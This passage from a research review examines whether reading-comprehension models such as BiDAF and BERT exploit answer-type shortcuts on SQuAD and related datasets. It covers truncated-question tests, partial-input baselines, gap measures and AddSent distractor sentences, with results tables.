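| SQuAD 1.1 | 11.8 | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| AddSent | 12.3 | 50.4 | 29.7 | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| NewsQA | 8.0 | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| TriviaQA | 19.0 | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| WikiHop | 3.6 | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |

Unlike those in the other datasets, WikiHop's questions are knowledge-base entries with the answer missing, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". The first token names the relation, which here shows that the answer is a country, a more specific type than a question word can convey. Without the rest of the question, in this example the person's name, BiDAF scored only 1.8 points lower.

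On SQuAD, the same kind of network scored only 14.9 points with the first token of the question, compared with 77.2 with the full question, which suggests that the question word alone does not make SQuAD easy. The second token adds 10 points, probably because it often completes the type, as in "How many" or "What year". The scores with four tokens are harder to interpret. "When did hackers get" includes "hackers", which leads to the right sentence, so the score of 44.6 reflects word overlap as well as answer type. Four tokens are also half of an average NewsQA question but only a fifth of an average TriviaQA question.

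Accuracy also fell little on the multiple-choice datasets, though Sugawara and colleagues used a different network for them. On RACE, a collection of English exams, cutting the question to one token lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 36.4%. Answer type probably explains little of this result, since the wrong options are usually of the same type as the correct one.

### How much the question word adds to an empty question

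Some of the 14.9 on SQuAD does not depend on "who" or "when", because a model that receives no question still has to choose a span and will sometimes be right. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) measured this with the larger version of BERT, again trained on full questions. On SQuAD 1.1 it scored 91.5 F1 with the full question, 15.2 with only the question word and 12.0 with an empty question, so the question word added about 3 points. It added more on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a passage, where the model scored 20.1 with only the question word and 6.7 with an empty question.

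Sen and Saffari ran a similar test on the smaller version of BERT, using the five datasets they had tried their entity rules on.

| Dataset | Full question (F1) | First half | First word | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 |

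The first word added 17.6 points on Natural Questions and 12.9 on NewsQA, but only 2.2 on QuAC and 1.4 on TriviaQA. The gain on Natural Questions makes sense, since "who", "when" and "where" open about two thirds of its questions. In TriviaQA the answer type often comes later in the question, in a phrase such as "which politician", and the long passages contain many candidates. These gains are rough because some points in every column are credit for blank answers.

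Sen and Saffari suggest that BERT may have overfitted more than BiDAF, because BERT scored 31.8 on TriviaQA when given only one word of the question, while BiDAF scored 12.5. But BERT scored 30.4 on TriviaQA with no question at all, so hardly any of the difference can come from the question word.

SQuAD 2.0 is the only dataset on which removing the last remaining word of the question raised the score. The reason is again the credit for blank answers. A model that leaves every answer blank when the question is empty scores about 50, and the larger BERT did this in the 2019 experiments, scoring 50.1. When Sen and Saffari's model received one word, it evidently tried to answer many of the questions. It lost marks on the unanswerable half and seldom earned any on the other half.

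### Questions unlike any in training

The larger BERT also scored 50.1 on SQuAD 2.0 when it received the question word, so it probably left nearly every question unanswered in that test too. Two versions of the same model, given nearly the same input, scored 27 points apart. The gap must come from how each version reacts to a question such as "Who", which is unlike anything in its training data, and not from the dataset. A low score on truncated questions may therefore mean only that the model handles them badly.

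High scores can mislead for the same reason. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested the reader from DrQA, a 2017 question-answering system, by shortening SQuAD questions one word at a time. At each step they removed a word that mattered little to the model's confidence, and they stopped when any further cut would have changed its answer. The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the right answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 80.6 F1 on the full questions and 31.7 on the shortened ones.

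One of their examples looks like type matching. The question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the model's confidence stayed around 0.9 even when the question was cut to "Where did practice Super". It fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 only when "Where" was removed. But the Tesla example ended with "did", which doesn't indicate an answer type. Feng and colleagues attribute such results to overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't include anything to lower a model's confidence on nonsense. When they trained the model further to be uncertain about shortened questions, the average length it needed rose to 5.0 words, while its accuracy on full questions hardly changed (77.4% before, 78.0% after). So the number of words a model can do without depends partly on its training, not just on the questions.

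### Easy and hard questions

In the 2018 work, Sugawara and colleagues also used truncated questions to split each dataset into easy and hard questions. They called a question hard if its answer was not in the passage sentence most similar to it and the model scored zero when given only two of its tokens. On SQuAD, 15.7% of questions were hard. With full questions, BiDAF scored 45.2 F1 on the hard ones, compared with 77.2 on the whole dataset. Sugawara and colleagues took drops like this as a sign that people might be overestimating recent progress.

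I would be wrong to read the whole drop that way, however, because the hard subset is partly defined by the model's own failures.

Removing the questions that BiDAF can answer from two words lowers its score by construction, because those are questions it is good at, for whatever reason. The sentence condition doesn't depend on the model, and applying it alone lowers BiDAF's score by 11 points, to 66.4. The other 21 points of the drop appear only after removing the questions on which BiDAF had scored with two words. Some of that may be a real loss of easy type cues, but the score doesn't separate that loss from the effect of removing questions BiDAF is good at. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Even if BiDAF had answered every question removed at this step perfectly, it would have averaged 49 on the remainder, not 45.

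The effect is most extreme on WikiHop, where BiDAF scored 2.6 F1 on the hard subset. This mostly confirms that the rest of the question seldom helped BiDAF when the first two tokens were not enough, so for WikiHop the test does give some evidence of reliance on those tokens. For SQuAD, a fairer comparison would use one model to pick the hard questions and score a different model on them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which evaluates AI judges of why AI agents fail, adds another caution. A score on such a subset counts only what a model gains over a shortcut, so it should be reported alongside the cases that the shortcut gets right and the model gets wrong.

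The hand annotation of the easy and hard questions is more useful for measuring how often the shortcut is available. Sugawara and colleagues read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset, 720 in all, without knowing which group a question came from. They assumed that the reader knows the expected answer type, and marked the questions that had only one candidate answer. In SQuAD, they marked 7 of the 30 easy questions (23.3%) and 3 of the 30 hard ones (10.0%). Easy questions were expected to have a single candidate more often, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two groups had the same underlying rate.

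Weighting the two samples by group size gives an estimate that 21% of SQuAD questions have a single candidate, which by this count means type matching alone can settle them. The samples are small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 34%. No sample from the other extractive and free-form datasets had more than 10%.

Having a single candidate answer also correlated only weakly with success. Across the datasets tested with BiDAF, its correlation with the model's score was 0.15, compared with 0.27 for needing only word matching and −0.29 for needing outside knowledge. Word overlap seems to have helped BiDAF more than a lack of rival candidates did.

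### Scrambled passages

Shuffling a passage keeps its names and dates but disturbs the relations between them. When Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences, BERT's F1 fell only from 75.6 to 70.5 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 33.3 to 32.4 on QuAC. It fell further on datasets with long passages, from 60.1 to 48.2 on NewsQA and from 58.7 to 38.7 on TriviaQA. These results have little bearing on answer type, because most SQuAD questions need only one sentence of the passage. Shuffling leaves that sentence intact, so a careful reader would also do well.

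Shuffling the words within each sentence is a harsher test. In the 2019 experiments, this reduced the larger BERT's score on SQuAD 1.1 from 91.5 to 62.1, but a version trained on shuffled sentences reached 82.4. Shuffled sentences still show which names they contain and which question words are near them, the two cues that context/type matching uses. The 82.4 may be somewhat too high because of how Sugawara and colleagues kept the answer intact. They cut each sentence into pieces as long as the answer and shuffled those. The cuts could split other names, so a model could learn to prefer unbroken ones.

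Another of their tests removed most of the information about type by replacing every word with its part of speech and a number, so that "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became three numbered nouns and "whom" became a numbered question word. Each word kept the same number throughout a passage, but the numbering changed between passages. A BERT model trained on this code could detect which question words recurred in the passage and could distinguish numerals from nouns, but it had almost no way to tell a person from a building, or "who" from "where". It still scored 61.2 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, two thirds of the score with real words. Much of SQuAD can therefore be answered by matching patterns that hardly involve entity types, which is evidence against the idea that named-entity answers are the main reason the dataset is easy.

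Sen and Saffari also corrupted the training data by replacing some of the correct answers with random spans from the same passage. With 50% random answers, BERT's F1 on answerable SQuAD questions fell only from 78.5 to 73.9, and with 90% it was still 32.1. They infer that some questions are trivially answerable. But 10% of SQuAD's answerable training questions is more than 8,000 correct examples, and random errors don't consistently favor any particular wrong answer. A model could learn a good deal from those examples, whether by shortcut or by reading.

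### Withholding the whole question or the whole passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) instead both trained and tested models on incomplete data, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. They paired each passage with a random question for the passage-only version, and replaced the passage with random text containing the candidate answers for the question-only version. In three of the datasets in the table below, the model must fill in a word missing from a sentence.

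| Dataset | Missing item | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test | a name, from 10 options | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | a person, from 3.5 options on average | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | an entity, with all names replaced by codes | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | a span | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On bAbI, a set of 20 tasks built from artificial stories, passage-only models exceeded 50% accuracy on 14 tasks. Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD and CNN were better constructed than the other datasets they tested. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim that SQuAD is easy, because a model can't score well on it without combining the question with the passage.

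Kaushik and Lipton's result is much weaker evidence against type matching, which needs the question word to supply the type and the passage to supply the candidates. Their passage-only model lacked the true question word and their question-only model lacked the real passage, so neither could match types in the usual way.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a failed partial-input test rules out one kind of shortcut but leaves others open. They give the verdict on SQuAD as an example of an inference that can mislead. Their experiments used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. They added a code word to each sentence, chosen so that the two words together gave away the label but neither did alone. A model could then score 100% with both sentences without understanding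 either, but could do no better than chance with only one. They found a milder case in real data, where a BERT model given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time, and adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%.

The outcome also depends on what replaces the missing part. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) built a question-only version of SQuAD 2.0 by inserting the answer at a random place in an unrelated passage. Their models scored between 93.5 and 98.5, compared with 4.0 in Kaushik and Lipton's test on SQuAD 1.1. Elazar and colleagues attribute the high scores to the models' background knowledge and grasp of grammar. A simpler explanation is that a phrase inserted into an unrelated passage stands out, and a model can learn to spot it without using the question.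 The answer didn't stand out in Kaushik and Lipton's version because the surrounding words were also random.

### Whether models use a cue that would be enough

A model's success on partial input shows only that the cue is enough for those questions. The same model may do something else given the full input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person learning a task from flawed examples. If the relevant text is removed, the person has to exploit the flaws, but with the full text they may still learn to do the task properly.

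They tested this on natural language inference with RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. They chose examples that a simpler or partial-input model got right, then rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the context would have been wrong every time. On one of their two datasets, RoBERTa gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, and in 42% for the sixth.

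Elazar and colleagues ran a comparable test on question answering. They took SQuAD 2.0 questions that a model had answered, replaced the passage with a random one, and checked whether the model switched to "no answer". Twelve models did so between 97.6% and 99.5% of the time. This is good evidence that these models did not match types alone, since a random passage will often contain a person or a date, and a model that only matched types would have returned it. But the test can't rule out context/type matching. As they acknowledge, a model that relies on word overlap would also pass, because a random passage shares few words with the question.

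### Large language models without the passage

Recent partial-input tests of large language models mostly withhold the passage to measure how much the models answer from memory. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models from the open OLMo family answered only 2.4% to 5.8% of SQuAD 1.1 questions correctly without the passage. On SQuAD 2.0 they got 52% to 56%, but the prompt allowed them to reply "unanswerable", which is right for about half of those questions. On *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, 12 models averaged 73% with the document and 31% without it.

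Neither test can measure type matching, because without a passage there are no candidates to choose from. Keeping the passage and shortening the question would be more relevant, but this is awkward to do with a chat model. Given a passage and the word "Who", the model will probably output a request for the rest of the question. Telling it to guess would produce an answer, but one that mainly reflects how well the model can predict what people ask about a passage, which may have little to do with how it handles a complete question.

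## Scores compared across question words, answer types and numbers of candidates

Researchers can also look for type matching by comparing a model's scores on different groups of questions, without altering any input. A model that matches types should do better when the answer belongs to a recognisable type, and better still when the passage has few other candidates of that type. But the groups usually differ in other ways, so a model that doesn't rely on type matching may also score higher on one of them. It therefore helps to compare the model's scores with people's scores on the same questions.

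### The 2016 baseline and people

Rajpurkar and colleagues made the first such comparison when they released SQuAD. They split development-set F1 by answer type, both for their logistic regression model and for people.

| Answer type | Logistic regression (F1) | People (F1) | People's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 72.1 | 93.9 | 21.8 |
| Other number | 62.5 | 92.9 | 30.4 |
| Person | 56.2 | 95.4 | 39.2 |
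| Location | 55.4 | 94.1 | 38.7 |
| Other named entity | 52.2 | 92.6 | 40.4 |
| Common noun phrase | 46.5 | 88.3 | 41.8 |
| Adjective phrase | 37.9 | 86.8 | 48.9 |
| Other | 34.8 | 86.1 | 51.3 |
| Clause | 34.3 | 84.5 | 50.2 |
| Verb phrase | 31.2 | 82.4 | 51.2 |

Weighted by each type's share of the answers, the model's scores averaged 59.0 on names, dates and numbers and 42.4 on everything else, a gap of 16.6 points. People's scores averaged 93.7 and 87.1, a gap of 6.6. Because people also scored higher on entity answers, a gap in a model's scores is not enough to establish a shortcut.

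The model's gap between entities and other answers is two and a half times as large as people's in points (16.6 against 6.6), but smaller as a ratio of points lost. People lost about twice as many points on other answers as on entities (12.9 against 6.3), while the model lost only 1.4 times as many (57.6 against 41.0).

The contrast between dates and persons is easier to interpret. The model scored 15.9 points higher on dates than on persons, while people scored 1.5 points lower on dates. A paragraph usually contains fewer dates than names of people, which helps a program that narrows the choice by type but should matter much less to someone who has understood the sentence. The model could narrow the choice this way because some of its features paired the question word with the parts of speech in a candidate span. Removing the part-of-speech features lowered its overall F1 only from 51.0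 to 49.7, but it also had features that paired question words with individual answer words, which could carry much of the same information.

### Short answers are easier to get exactly right

Names also tend to be shorter than other answers and to have clearer boundaries. In the weaving-school passage, "Who designed the new building?" has one sensible answer, "Emil Krag". "How did Holm pay for the school?" could have "money from Pieter Vos" as its reference answer. A reader who answers "with money from Pieter Vos" has understood the passage equally well but gets 0 on exact match and 0.89 on F1. A higher score on entity answers may therefore come from the scoring rather than from a shortcut.

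In *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*, Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022) trained a classifier to sort questions into five broad types and measured the average answer length for each type in the training data.

| What the question asks for | SQuAD (words) | NewsQA (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2.08 | 2.07 |
| Place | 2.78 | 2.87 |
| Person | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Other thing | 3.04 | 4.27 |
| Description | 5.82 | 7.62 |

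Answers to description questions are about twice as long as answers about persons in SQuAD, and nearly three times as long in NewsQA, so a difference between a model's scores on those two groups could reflect length as well as type. Length is much less likely to explain a difference between persons and places, whose answers have almost the same average length. Length could explain part of the logistic regression's higher score on dates, because most date and number answers in SQuAD are a single word.

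None of the published comparisons below matches questions by answer length. Some reduce this problem by comparing only entity answers with each other, or by measuring human performance on the same groups of questions.

### Readers trained only on names, dates and numbers

*Unsupervised Question Answering by Cloze Translation* describes question-answering models trained without SQuAD questions. A program picked named entities, including dates and numbers, from Wikipedia paragraphs and turned the clause around each one into a question, so every answer in the training data was an entity. For example, "they joined with ___ to defeat him" became "Who did they join with to defeat him?"

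The best reader, based on the larger version of BERT, scored 64.5 F1 on SQuAD questions whose answers a tagger marked as entities and 47.9 on the rest. A version of BiDAF with an extra attention layer scored 58.9 and 23.0 on the same two groups. The paper attributes BERT's smaller drop to its earlier training on ordinary text, which let it learn the role that names play in a sentence instead of just imitating the tagger.

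BERT's gap of 16.6 points equals that of the logistic regression, which trained on every type of answer. The match is partly luck, since the two analyses sorted answers differently, but it suggests that training on entities alone did not add much to BERT's gap. BiDAF's gap of 35.9 points probably does reflect its training. Neither BERT's gap nor BiDAF's shows that an ordinary SQuAD reader relies on answer type, because a reader trained only on entity answers would be expected to do worse on others.

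The BERT reader scored highest on "when" questions and poorly on "what" questions. The paper's explanation for this difference is the number of plausible answers in the passage, but answer length could also have contributed.

Another of the experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the question word. To make training questions, the program removed the answer from the clause, scrambled and dropped some of the remaining words, and put a question word in front. A smaller BERT trained on these questions scored 42.1 F1 on SQuAD if the question word was chosen at random, and 46.1 if it suited the answer, such as "when" for a date. Learning which question words go with which answer types thus added 4 points. BERT could still have inferred the type from other words in the question, so the full effect of the answer type may be larger.

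Training on entities also worked better than training on noun phrases in general, by an average of 8.9 F1 for the smaller BERT, although noun phrases cover 84% of SQuAD's answers and entities only 52%. A SQuAD passage has on average 14 entities and 33 noun phrases. The work suggests that a model trained on entities has fewer candidates to consider, which apparently made up for the answers that were not entities.

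### Questions that six readers all got right

Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, compared readers with ordinary training. They collected the answers of six systems to the SQuAD development set: BiDAF, ReasoNet and FusionNet, each as a single model and as an ensemble. They called a question easy if all six gave an exact match, which was true of 55.6% of questions, and hard if none of the six answers matched even partly, which was true of 4.1%. (Sugawara and colleagues used the same two words for a split based on truncated questions.)

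| Answer type | Questions | Easy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 968 | 83.4 |
| Number | 618 | 73.5 |
| Person | 956 | 69.7 |
| Location | 632 | 69.0 |
| Organisation | 573 | 63.2 |
| Other entity | 606 | 68.3 |
| All entities | 4,353 | 72.1 |
| Not an entity | 6,217 | 44.4 |

The difference between entities and other answers is 28 points, but "easy" requires six exact matches, which makes long answers especially unlikely to qualify. Rondeau and Hazen also measured how well a single property of a question predicts whether it is easy or hard. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the property correctly ranks a random pair of questions, one from inside the group and one from outside. A value of 0.5 is chance level. Having an entity as the answer predicted that a question was easy with an AUC of 0.63, but predicted that it was hard with an AUC of only 0.54. So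 entity answers often helped the readers get a perfect result but seldom prevented complete failure, as one would expect if much of the advantage came from making it easier to select the exact answer phrase. There is also a bias against entities, because a wrong long phrase is more likely than a wrong name to share a word with the right answer by chance.

Their analysis of rival candidates is better evidence for type matching. Among questions with entity answers, the share of easy ones fell as the number of entities of the same type in the passage rose. That number predicted easy questions with an AUC of 0.59 and hard ones with 0.62. It therefore predicted complete failure at least as well as complete success, so trouble with exact answer boundaries is unlikely to be the main reason. The comparison also holds the kind of answer roughly constant, though it still mixes dates, which are short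 and have few rivals, with persons. A passage with ten people in it may also be harder for human readers, but there are no human scores for the same groups.

Some individual errors look like type matching. One question asks when the National Football League will use Roman numerals again to number the Super Bowl. The word "when" suggests a date, but the correct answer is "Super Bowl LI". All the systems answered "June 4, 2014", the only date in the passage, which is the day the league announced that it would suspend the practice.

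Rondeau and Hazen concluded that the models behaved as if they followed the context/type matching heuristic, although they doubted that the networks actually worked this way. Their combined predictor, which included answer type, rival candidates and nearby question words, reached an AUC of 0.71 for easy questions, so much of what made a question easy remained unexplained. That figure may be slightly too high, because they fitted and tested the predictor on the same questions. Standard readability measures were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54.

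### A method for measuring the gap

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of comparison into a general measure and applied it to seven suspected shortcuts. For answer type, they thought a passage with several names of the right type might cause errors in a model that had reduced the task to recognising entities.

Their program first finds the entities in the passage that match the question word, such as persons for "who", and counts them. It then splits the development set into questions whose count is at or below some threshold and questions above it. From each group it draws 800 questions at random, computes the model's exact match on them, and repeats this 100 times. It discards the most extreme 2.5% of scores at each end, which leaves a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U* for each group. The reported gap is the distance between the two ranges, or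 zero if they overlap:

gap = max(0, *L₁* − *U₂*, *L₂* − *U₁*)

The program tries different thresholds and keeps the one that gives the largest gap.

A gap calculated this way is much smaller than the difference between the groups' scores. Suppose a model scores 84% on one group and 76% on the other. With samples of 800, the lower bound for the better group is about 81.5% and the upper bound for the weaker group is about 79.0%, so the reported gap is 2.5 points although the scores differ by 8. A difference of about 5 points would usually be reported as zero. The measure rarely reports an effect that isn't there, but a zero does not mean that the cue had no effect.

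A model's scores can also differ between two groups of questions because one group is harder. To estimate how much of a gap this explains, Mikula and colleagues ran the same calculation on the annotators of SQuAD's development set, scoring their answers against each other's. They used the smallest gap among these comparisons as the human figure, so it is a low estimate of the difference in difficulty and, if anything, makes models look more reliant on a cue than they are.

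### Entity counts compared with other cues

The table gives the gaps, in points of exact match, for the entity count, the answer's distance from the nearest question word, and the answer's length. The first five readers are networks from 2018 to 2020 that were fine-tuned on SQuAD. T0 and Flan-T5 are models from the early 2020s that were trained to follow instructions on many tasks, and they received no further training for this test. SQuAD was among the training tasks for Flan-T5 but not for T0.

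| Reader | Entity count | Distance from question words | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 2.5 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 3.2 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 2.7 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| T5-Large | 1.6 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.9 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| T0 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 16.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.0 | 1.9 | 13.6 |
| People | 0.7 | 0.3 | 13.6 |

The answer-length column is direct evidence of the confound. People's exact match drops as sharply on long answers as most models' does, which Mikula and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of deciding where a long answer starts and stops. For distance, however, people show almost no gap, while the five SQuAD-trained readers show gaps of 4.7 to 8.6 points. Natural difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for those gaps, and the readers probably did depend on nearby question words.

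The entity count lies in between. The three smaller SQuAD-trained readers have gaps about 2 points larger than the human gap, and RoBERTa-Large's gap is almost the same as the human one. The underlying difference is probably about 8 points for BERT-Base and 6 for people, judging by how much the sampling ranges remove, so most of BERT-Base's difference would appear in human answers too. T0 has the largest gap even though it never trained on SQuAD. It may have learned this pattern from other question-answering datasets, or its long answers may not have matched the required form exactly, as its answer-length gap suggests.

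This column also probably does not measure confusion between rival names. According to the appendix by Mikula and colleagues, the largest gap for BERT-Base came at a threshold of zero, which separates passages with no entity that suits the question word from passages with at least one. A passage with one person therefore falls in the same group as a passage with ten. The weaker group has 5,006 of the 10,570 questions, but the paper does not state which group that is. It is probably the one with no matching entity, because the answer there is usually some other kind of phrase, and the six readers in the 2018 analysis did much worse on such answers.

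If so, models did better when matching entities were present, the reverse of what Mikula and colleagues expected. Type matching would produce that pattern, but so would the shorter answers in that group. Their entity gap controls for answer length only to the extent that the human figure reflects its effect.

### Scores after training against the cue

Mikula and colleagues also tried three training methods to remove the entity gap in BERT-Base. Resampling repeats questions from the rarer group until both groups are equally common in training. LearnedMixin first trains a separate model to exploit the cue, then trains the main model in combination with it, so that the main model gains little from learning the cue itself. Confidence regularisation trains the main model to be less certain on questions that the cue-exploiting model finds easy. The table shows each method's effect on the gap, on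 SQuAD exact match in the weaker group, and on F1 on three datasets that the model had not trained on, including AdversarialQA, whose question writers were trying to fool a model.

| Training | Entity gap | Weaker group (exact match) | AdversarialQA (F1) | Natural Questions (F1) | TriviaQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 78.6 | 29.8 | 67.8 | 46.1 |
| Resampling | 1.6 | 79.4 | 30.9 | 69.3 | 46.4 |
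| LearnedMixin | 0.0 | 75.6 | 29.7 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 2.4 | 79.5 | 28.8 | 73.7 | 48.1 |

LearnedMixin removed the gap completely, but the weaker group lost 3 points, so the stronger group must have lost more. The model also lost 9.5 points on Natural Questions. Confidence regularisation barely changed the gap but gained 5.9 points on Natural Questions. Resampling had the most encouraging result. It narrowed the gap and raised scores slightly everywhere, but the gains were at most 1.5 points and came from a single training run.

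Researchers often judge such methods by scores on other datasets, assuming that a model that no longer uses a shortcut will do better on unfamiliar data. For the entity cue, these results don't support that assumption. Mikula and colleagues suggest that the datasets share shortcuts, so a model can keep using one and still do well on all of them. That is plausible, but LearnedMixin may also just have produced a worse model overall, in which case its low score on Natural Questions has little to do with entities.

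### Ten later models

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, applied the same measure to ten SQuAD-trained models. Five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, and the team trained the other five. All were fine-tuned models of the BERT and T5 generation, far smaller than the leading language models of 2026. The gaps here are percentages of a model's accuracy, not percentage points.

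| Cue | Smallest gap (%) | Largest gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 10.2 | 16.8 |
| Distance from question words | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| Entity match | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Rare words shared by question and answer | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Words shared by question and passage | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The entity cue again had a much smaller effect than nearby question words, and BERT-Base had the largest entity gap. The entity column most likely measures the number of matching entities, which is how Mikula and colleagues (2024) define the cue. Štefánik and colleagues (2025) define it as the assumption that the answer contains the first entity of the type the question asks for, which would combine type with position. Their description is probably loose, because they used the 2024 team's published code and credit that team with the cue, and the gaps are of similar size for the models both teams tested.

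Štefánik and colleagues then tested whether scores on other datasets can be used to identify the models that depend least on shortcuts. They ranked the ten models by score on each dataset and by reliance on each cue, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. They also trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured its average gap on SQuAD across the cues. One of the datasets, SearchQA, pairs quiz questions with text from a search engine.

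| Dataset | τ with average reliance | τ with entity-match reliance | Average gap after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.42 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.54 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 0.49 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.27 | 16.2 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 0.20 | 3.2 |

Scores on TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA were about as informative about reliance in general as scores on SQuAD itself, while scores on SearchQA and Natural Questions were nearly useless. T5-Large, for instance, had the best score of the ten models on Natural Questions, but its average gap was 4.7%, against 3.6% for the least reliant model. No dataset was a good guide to reliance on the entity cue. With only ten models, a τ below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance, and only NewsQA is above that. A good score on an unfamiliar dataset is therefore weak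 evidence that a model doesn't rely on matching answer types.

The last column shows that training on TriviaQA or SearchQA made RoBERTa-Large about five times as dependent on the cues as training on SQuAD did. TriviaQA's answers are mostly names, but the breakdown by cue in earlier experiments by Mikula and colleagues suggests that the increase came mainly from answer length rather than type matching. When they trained RoBERTa-Large on TriviaQA instead of SQuAD, its entity gap rose from 0.9 to 3.9 points, while its answer-length gap rose from 10.9 to 43.2. Answer length accounted for about three quarters of the total increase across the seven cues, and the entity count for about 7%. The model had apparently learned to give short answers, and it got only about a fifth of the long answers exactly right. Training on Natural Questions raised the entity gap more, to 5.4 points, but lowered the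 answer-length gap to 8.2, so longer answers are a less likely explanation for that increase. Training on AdversarialQA brought the entity gap down to zero.

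## Tests that add or replace names in the passage

Editing the passage measures a model's reliance on answer type more directly than comparing two groups of questions, which may not be equally hard. A researcher can score the same question before and after the edit, which removes most of the doubt about difficulty. For example, if a passage contains only one date, adding a second halves the chance that type matching alone will find the answer to a "when" question, without changing the correct answer.

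The wording of the added sentence matters, though. If the question about the weaving school is "When did the school open?", adding "Lars Berg was born in 1934" to the passage introduces little more than a rival date, while adding "The bakery next door opened in 1934" also repeats the question's verb. A model that answers "1934" with the bakery sentence but not with the one about Berg is using nearby words as well as answer type. Most published tests use sentences like the one about the bakery.

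### How AddSent builds a distractor

Jia and Liang (2017) introduced AddSent, the best-known of these tests, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. In four steps, it creates a distractor, a sentence that offers a wrong answer without changing the right one, and adds it to the end of a SQuAD passage.

A program first alters the question so that a sentence built from it cannot answer the original. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for words with similar embeddings. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list that has one fixed answer for each of 26 types. For any person, the fake answer is "Jeff Dean." The program uses about 50 grammatical rules to combine the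 altered question and the fake answer into a statement, in this case "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers then fix the grammar, and other workers remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

AddSent's answer types are sometimes very loose. In one example, the tagger labelled the real answer only as a proper noun, so AddSent used another proper noun, "Central Park", as the fake answer, although the question does not ask for a park.

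Up to five sentences per question remain after the last step. AddSent runs the model on all of them and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. A milder version, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random. Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set. The table gives F1 for some of them.

| Reader | Original passage | AddOneSent | AddSent |
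|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Match-LSTM | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 |
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| Average of all sixteen | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison with people than AddSent, which counts the worst of up to five attempts and so gives a person more chances to slip. With one random distractor, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost 28.8 on average. The distractor clearly caused the models' errors. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely (two versions each of Match-LSTM and BiDAF) got a question wrong after the edit, they had picked something from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

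### Copied question words

It is much less clear that type matching caused them. One SQuAD question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage mentions two quarterbacks, Peyton Manning and John Elway, and an ensemble of BiDAF models correctly answered "John Elway". It switched to "Jeff Dean" after AddSent appended this sentence:

> Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.

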